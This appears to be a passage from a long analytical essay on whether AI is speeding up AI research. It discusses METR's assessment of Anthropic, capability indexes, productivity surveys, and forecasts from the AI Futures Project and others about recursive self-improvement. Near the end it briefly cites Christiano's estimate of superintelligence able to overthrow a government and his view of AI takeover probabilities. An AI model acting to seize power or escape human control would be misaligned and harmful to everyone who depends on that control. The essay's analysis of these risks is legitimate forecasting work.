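AI can write most of a company's code while speeding up its research only slightly. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. AI takes over 80 percent of that code, but checking it takes the researcher half as long as writing it would have. The same work now takes 32 hours, so the researcher is 1.25 times as fast. If everyone at the company gains this much, and labor counts for about a third of research effort, as the companies' spending suggests, progress speeds up by only about 8 percent (the cube root of 1.25 is about 1.08). The pace then stays at that level unless the better models save researchers still more time.

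### Code and research work done by AI

AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, though it rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports a similar gap at Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most production code by October but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

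Long tasks are also harder for AI inside companies than in tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published comparable detail.

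Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each of its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

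The argument depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If coding and other work matter equally and each can partly replace the other (a σ of 1, in the terms used earlier), eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding has only a third of the weight, the gain is the cube root of 8, which is 2. If instead all research needs the two in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, output can at most double, and so can the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that other work is not such a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code adds little.

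A commenter on Kwa's post describes how the extra code could add little. A team might use it to test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. The code would work, but most of it would go into ideas the team later dropped.

### How much faster workers get

People can report that AI speeds up their work when it actually slows them down. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

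That trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR has struggled to repeat it with newer ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that its later trial systematically missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably some of the keenest users of AI as well. METR concluded that its new estimate was likely a lower bound on the true gain. It attributed the problem mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, although it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who refuse to work without AI probably do benefit from it, but a trial can't measure how much if they won't take part.

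In a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, the reported gain depended on whether the question was about speed or value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a difference of this kind. For example, someone may use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but if they needed only two, the value of their work increases by less than their speed.

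Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure gives reason for caution about the other two, because the trial from that year found that work had slowed down when people thought it had sped up. But the survey and the trial covered different people and work, so both could be right.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have the same weakness. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on Anthropic to define its claim precisely and suggested that a third party interview the staff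 instead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did so later that year. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, between mid-August and late October, and did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents.

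METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In the form that Epoch AI uses for mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers correctly is:

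chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88 percent of the time. This method puts models that took different tests on one scale, provided the tests overlap enough, so researchers don't have to run old models on the newest tests or new models on tests that have become too easy.

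Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

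Unreleased models account for some of the increase. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who had only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its pace had not lastingly changed.

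When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

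Rodriguez also reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gets 1.4 by a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Once Ord allows for that jump, the rest of the line is less steep. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute that grows steadily on average can still reach the models in large steps. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but are the part that Anthropic did not redact.

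Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the detail on bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him as saying that publication would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster".

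Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together, and not all of the METR staff on the project settled on a figure of about two. The evidence that outsiders can't see could support the finding more strongly than they can tell, but it is unlikely to make the estimate precise.

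### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current increase in the pace of progress, not 80 percent of the progress itself. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table applies the same 80 percent share to other estimates of the pace.

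| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without AI's contribution | How many times faster AI makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

This arithmetic assumes that progress without AI would have continued at least at its old rate. If progress would have slowed because ideas had become harder to find, AI is contributing more than the table shows.

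The public case for the 80 percent relies partly on ruling out other causes. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it lasted. Rodriguez also cites the timing, since the scores began rising faster in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. The start of the acceleration is therefore little evidence of its present cause.

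Staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the whole company's.

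A twelvefold gain per worker could be consistent with a doubling of progress. If labor counts for a third of research effort and compute stays fixed, 12 times the labor multiplies effort by about 2.3. But the observed doubling doesn't confirm the twelvefold figure, since labor might count for more and the gain per worker might be much smaller. The polls and the index are compatible across a wide range of true values, so they give each other only limited support.

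The interviews were more useful for finding out what AI does. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher quoted by Rodriguez said that giving Claude ten ideas to see which ones worked had led to very promising directions. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". This is consistent with AI completing 26 percent of work under light supervision, if most of that work is routine.

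METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR had access to a kind of internal data that Whitfill and Wu lacked, so its finding matters for the dispute over whether experiments limit recursive self-improvement. But it is only weak evidence that they don't, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and is not confident in its final view.

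### What the benchmarks leave out

Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers a computer or a grader can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. An acceleration there might not extend to research that is hard to grade. In software, for example, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a benchmark's automated tests, according to one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026.

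Benchmarks can also understate progress. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, further improvement barely changes their scores, and METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found that these abilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

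These errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Neglecting tasks that are hard to grade is probably the more serious error for recursive self-improvement, because those tasks include deciding which research to do.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and more organisational investment. Google DeepMind thus had a high share of AI-written code without the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic.

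By contrast, in a November 29 interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true if, as Naam suggests, companies need AI's help just to keep their old pace. The pace may also have changed since the October report. Without figures from the company, the interview is weaker evidence than the report.

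OpenAI's evidence comes from an earlier stage of building a model. It published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all pieces of the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely continuations, and lowering the loss from 1.10 to 0.69 lowers the perplexity from 3 to 2.

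In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the last. Something other than the ordinary trend must therefore explain the acceleration, such as better methods or a much faster increase in compute.

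The sevenfold figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 1.9 because there is no settled way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability. The test also measured loss on OpenAI's own code, and a model that predicts code much better may not have improved as much at other things. The available evidence doesn't establish how much of the fall came from AI doing research. OpenAI placed the largest effect in the future, saying in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

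### An acceleration that began with reasoning models

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI could do much of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used them to predict the next six months of scores, then added more data and repeated this. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

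Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines predicted best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

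WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

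The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen linearly at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. People developed the methods behind this change, so the faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

This also makes the 1.9 harder to interpret. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, six months before reasoning models existed, so some of the increase at Anthropic could be a delayed effect of the switch to reasoning models. METR lists an unusually low earlier growth rate as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

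The two indexes also differ. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding and work by agents, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. If so, Anthropic's index better shows whether a feedback loop is starting, and Epoch's may miss the beginning of one.

### Faster progress and a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August 2026 it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had already passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's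 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

This threshold concerns the pace of progress, and a company can cross it without a self-sustaining loop. If the pace doubles and stays there, five years produce ten years of progress at the old rate. If it keeps doubling every year, starting at twice the old rate, five years produce 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years of progress. The two cases look the same in the first year, and METR has only about a year of data since the acceleration began.

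METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, as they would if the software loop were getting stronger. But a company can also speed up its research for a while by giving AI agents a larger share of its computing power. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for AI coding is an extreme example. If that share has now reached 5 percent, it can grow at most another twentyfold. After that, any increase in research effort would have to come from more chips or better AI, and only gains from better AI would show that the software loop can sustain itself. Chan and colleagues judge that it cannot yet do so. By one estimate, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself.

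## How self-improvement changes the forecast date

Good's intelligence explosion cannot change the date of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it begins only once machines have surpassed people. For self-improvement to change the date, AI must speed up research while it is still worse than people at much other work. The date then depends on how early the speed-up starts and how quickly it grows.

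Suppose HLMI is 20 years of progress away at today's pace, which puts it in late 2046. If AI instead doubles the pace every four years, starting now, the pace after t years is 2^(t/4) times today's. The progress made by then, counted in years at today's pace, is:

progress = (4 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/4) − 1)

Progress reaches 20 years' worth after about 8.6 years, so HLMI arrives in mid-2035, about 11 years sooner. If AI starts to help only when three quarters of the progress is done, the first 15 years pass as before and the remaining five years' worth takes 3.6 years. HLMI then arrives after 18.6 years, only 1.4 years sooner than without AI's help.

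The table gives the wait, in years, for other assumptions, with the speed-up starting now.

| Progress remaining at today's pace | Pace stays constant | Pace doubles every 8 years | Every 4 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 20 years | 20 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 40 years | 40 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 7.8 |

One forecaster might estimate that HLMI is 10 years away at the current pace of progress, and another might estimate 40. Their forecast dates are 30 years apart if the pace stays constant, but only three and a half years apart if it doubles every two years. A strong self-improvement loop therefore makes the forecast date depend less on how much progress remains and more on how quickly the pace doubles. METR's one year of data is too little to measure that doubling time well.

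### Davidson's model of gradual automation

Tom Davidson built a model of this kind in 2023, in a report for Open Philanthropy called *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He kept Cotra's idea that a large enough training run produces human-level AI, but let AI take over work gradually on the way there. The model repeats these steps:

1. Investors pay for chips and for research on better hardware and software.
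2. The chips and software available determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
3. The effective compute of that run determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
4. AI does those tasks alongside people, both in research and in the wider economy, so output rises.
5. Research improves hardware and software, higher output pays for more investment, and the cycle starts again.

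AI that can do a fifth of research tasks already speeds up research a little, although the tasks left to people limit the gain. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as he and Cotra had expected, that increase would take about seven years. His median estimate was about three years, because automation and rising investment speed up the growth.

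Davidson's model explains how a self-improvement loop could start before HLMI, but it gives no firmer date than Cotra's model. Davidson still had to guess how much effective compute full automation needs and how large the gap is between partial and full automation. In 2023 nobody had seen AI automate a large share of research, so there was little evidence to check either guess against.

### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

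*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how such a loop might run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, so the loop gets going before AI matches people at everything. AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

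Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 for the median. A forecast's most likely year can be years earlier than its median when the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

The group's later dates come from a new model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced that December. It has three stages:

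- **Coding.** AI takes over the programming, so researchers can set up experiments faster, though they still need compute to run them.
- **Research judgement.** AI takes over choosing and interpreting experiments, so the company learns more from the same amount of compute.
- **Takeoff.** AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates if AI's abilities improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

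The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous one. Much of the difference came from one assumption, that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. People who agreed on nearly everything else could therefore give dates years apart because they disagreed about how much AI helps early on.

The table shows how two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then changed their forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. It is reached roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

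| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

Because the milestone gets harder halfway down, the forecasts moved further than the dates suggest.

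Coding tests caused most of the first change in the forecast date. The AI Futures Project had assumed that METR's time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. After METR revised its data and tested newer models, Kokotajlo changed the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required for an automated coder, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because he was impressed when he used Claude Opus 4.6. This was a judgement about how good a coder has to be, which no measurement could have settled. With a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

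By August the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons. It acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates growth in AI companies' revenue, and the other growth in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates, which hardly differed from the earlier ones.

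In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in their earlier scenario with what had happened. They found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's run from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This projection leaves out the slower growth in compute and staff that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected.

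### The update of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used figures from METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. They estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. (The earlier figure of 1.6 is slightly lower because it compares the present pace with what it would be now without AI.) This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave the earliest dates.

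All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That second milestone is close to HLMI but leaves out physical work.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
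|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each capability-index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated histories with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

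The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so a date in 2027 requires only that the recent pace continues and that the forecasters have judged the requirement correctly. But the agreement among the five methods counts for less than five separate confirmations would, because several depend on Anthropic's data and one depends on the staff reports that METR considered very weak evidence.

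February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. It comes from keeping only the histories that match a speed-up of 1.7, which treats that number as known, although METR's range for the total pace starts at 1.3. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates moved later, because most of the histories that reach 1.7 grow faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months.

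The model had given the speed-up only a 4 percent chance, so someone who trusted the model would need very strong evidence to accept that the speed-up was real. METR's finding would have to be 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one just to make the two possibilities equally likely (0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24). Lifland and colleagues reasonably concluded instead that the model had been wrong. They looked for the error in its parameters and structure but came to no strong conclusions. They are therefore using the model to convert the speed-up into a date without knowing why it failed to predict the speed-up.

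Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion from the same evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. He moved strongly towards earlier dates on the first but only moderately on the second. He breaks the loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labor. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, since about two years' worth of ordinary progress brought a large increase in labor.
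2. More labor produces more research effort overall. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps. It doesn't test the milder view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.
3. More effort produces better AI. Some of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, so Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger too.

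The milder view in the second stage would rule out an intelligence explosion, but it might hardly affect the date of HLMI. In the example with 20 years of progress remaining and a pace that doubles every four years, HLMI arrives after 8.6 years. It arrives after 8.7 years if the pace can never exceed four times today's, and after 11.1 years if the limit is twice today's, which is still far less than 20. Such a limit would delay HLMI more if far more than 20 years of progress remained.

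### Why forecasters still disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Patel recalls that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind mainly because of METR's finding and AI's progress in mathematics, a field he compares with AI research.

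Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He reasons that AI will start to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of similar past cases could supply a probability of an AI takeover, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

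Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who earlier helped to estimate r, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence within about three years. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil still expects progress in the meantime, and by the end of 2027 he expects AI to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

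Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree about whether a software-only singularity is likely. In such a singularity, the loop keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude without more compute or outside data. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen. He doubts steps 4 and 5 of the original argument more than steps 2 and 3.

Disagreement about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce superintelligence quickly can be enough to make forecasts differ widely. Suppose two people agree that there is a 70 percent chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. One thinks that, if this happens, an explosion has an 80 percent chance of producing superintelligence by the same date, which makes the overall chance 56 percent. The other thinks the chance of that is 25 percent, which makes the overall chance about 18 percent.

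Medians make forecasters' disagreement look larger than it is. A forecaster who puts 56 percent on arrival before 2029 has a median before that year. One who puts 18 percent on the same period needs another 32 points from slower kinds of progress to reach 50 percent, which may take until 2040. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo thought the difference in their probabilities was not huge.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), the economist who checked METR's result, places the disagreement slightly later in the argument. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and Tadepalli points out that this is no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become better than experts at everything else. People who expect HLMI late often accept that AI research will accelerate, but think a lack of data from other fields will slow progress there.

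Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, offers two replies. First, better learning algorithms tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked well for writing text and generating images. Second, AI researchers themselves made most of the improvements in data. In a study that Patel commissioned with the Princeton student Jerry Han, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. The gains came mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic text. This work does not require experts in medicine or law, so AI could take it over.

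These replies make it likely that faster AI research would spread some of its benefits widely. They are weaker for work where good examples are scarce or feedback is slow, because filtering helps only if useful data already exist. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects generations of progress within a year to close such gaps, so his argument still depends on whether the loop keeps accelerating.

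Other views fall between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring similar statements from the AI companies for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people who worry about extreme AI risks still expect them in a few years, not a few months. It also describes the AI safety community as a small world, so the many forecasts that moved in November are partly a shared reaction to the same report.

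### How much of the models rests on judgement

The uplift method from August shows how far a date can depend on a few guesses. It assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially, so the wait for an automated coder is:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table changes one guess at a time.

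| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

Every value in the table has some support. The requirement of 32 is the full model's middle estimate, and the figure of 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR's trial found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low. The dates still fall less than two years apart, so the uncertainty in the inputs changes the forecast relatively little. But every row assumes that the trend continues, so none applies if growth in uplift stalls because AI remains unreliable at some essential part of the work.

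The full model has more such inputs, including how much weight each forecaster gives to time horizons, uplift and revenue. Another is the parameter for how fast AI's research judgement improves, which had central values of 2.3, 2.69 and 3 for the three people who set it in August. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. Opus 5 scored near chance on *TASTE*, where the answers are other researchers' preferences. Nobody knows which test better measures the judgement that research needs.

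The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his values for it. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that his three methods agreed, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates. But he had based his doubling time partly on the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, so his guesses were less independent than they might seem.

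The forecasters also adjust the model's answers by hand. The model used for *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder. Lifland moved his own median later, to 2030, to allow for unknown errors, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, cut the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. These adjustments are sensible, since the group had already found one omission, the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. The published forecasts are therefore the opinions of well-informed people who used a model.

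The November forecasts also include a judgement about what caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments probably grew faster than usual. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute as they become more productive, and METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself multiply the pace of progress by 1.24.

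Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as they report. To explain METR's finding by AI's help alone, he had previously assumed that each researcher worked seven times as fast. He now calculates that if this were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates from this that they work only about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

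These numbers weaken the case that AI caused most of the acceleration, but they don't account for all of it. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, well short of METR's 1.9, and the OpenAI question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI to be somewhat larger. If it is, the loop is weaker than Lifland and colleagues assume but still stronger than most people thought in early 2026.

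The slow growth Naam found in the length of real research tasks AI can complete also falls short of *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the finding that AI's contribution to progress is ahead of the scenario, because AI could speed up research through many short tasks while remaining poor at long ones. But the slow growth makes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less likely, since such a researcher must handle long tasks too. The comparison with the scenario is also unstable. In August, AI's measured speed-up of research lagged further behind *AI 2027* than the other metrics did, and three months later the same forecasters put it five months ahead.

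Most of these dates also assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can. The AI Futures Project decided in August to forecast what happens if progress is as fast as technically feasible, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies only if nobody slows down. If governments or companies limit AI development, the dates would be later than these forecasts.

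## What expert surveys and past forecasts show

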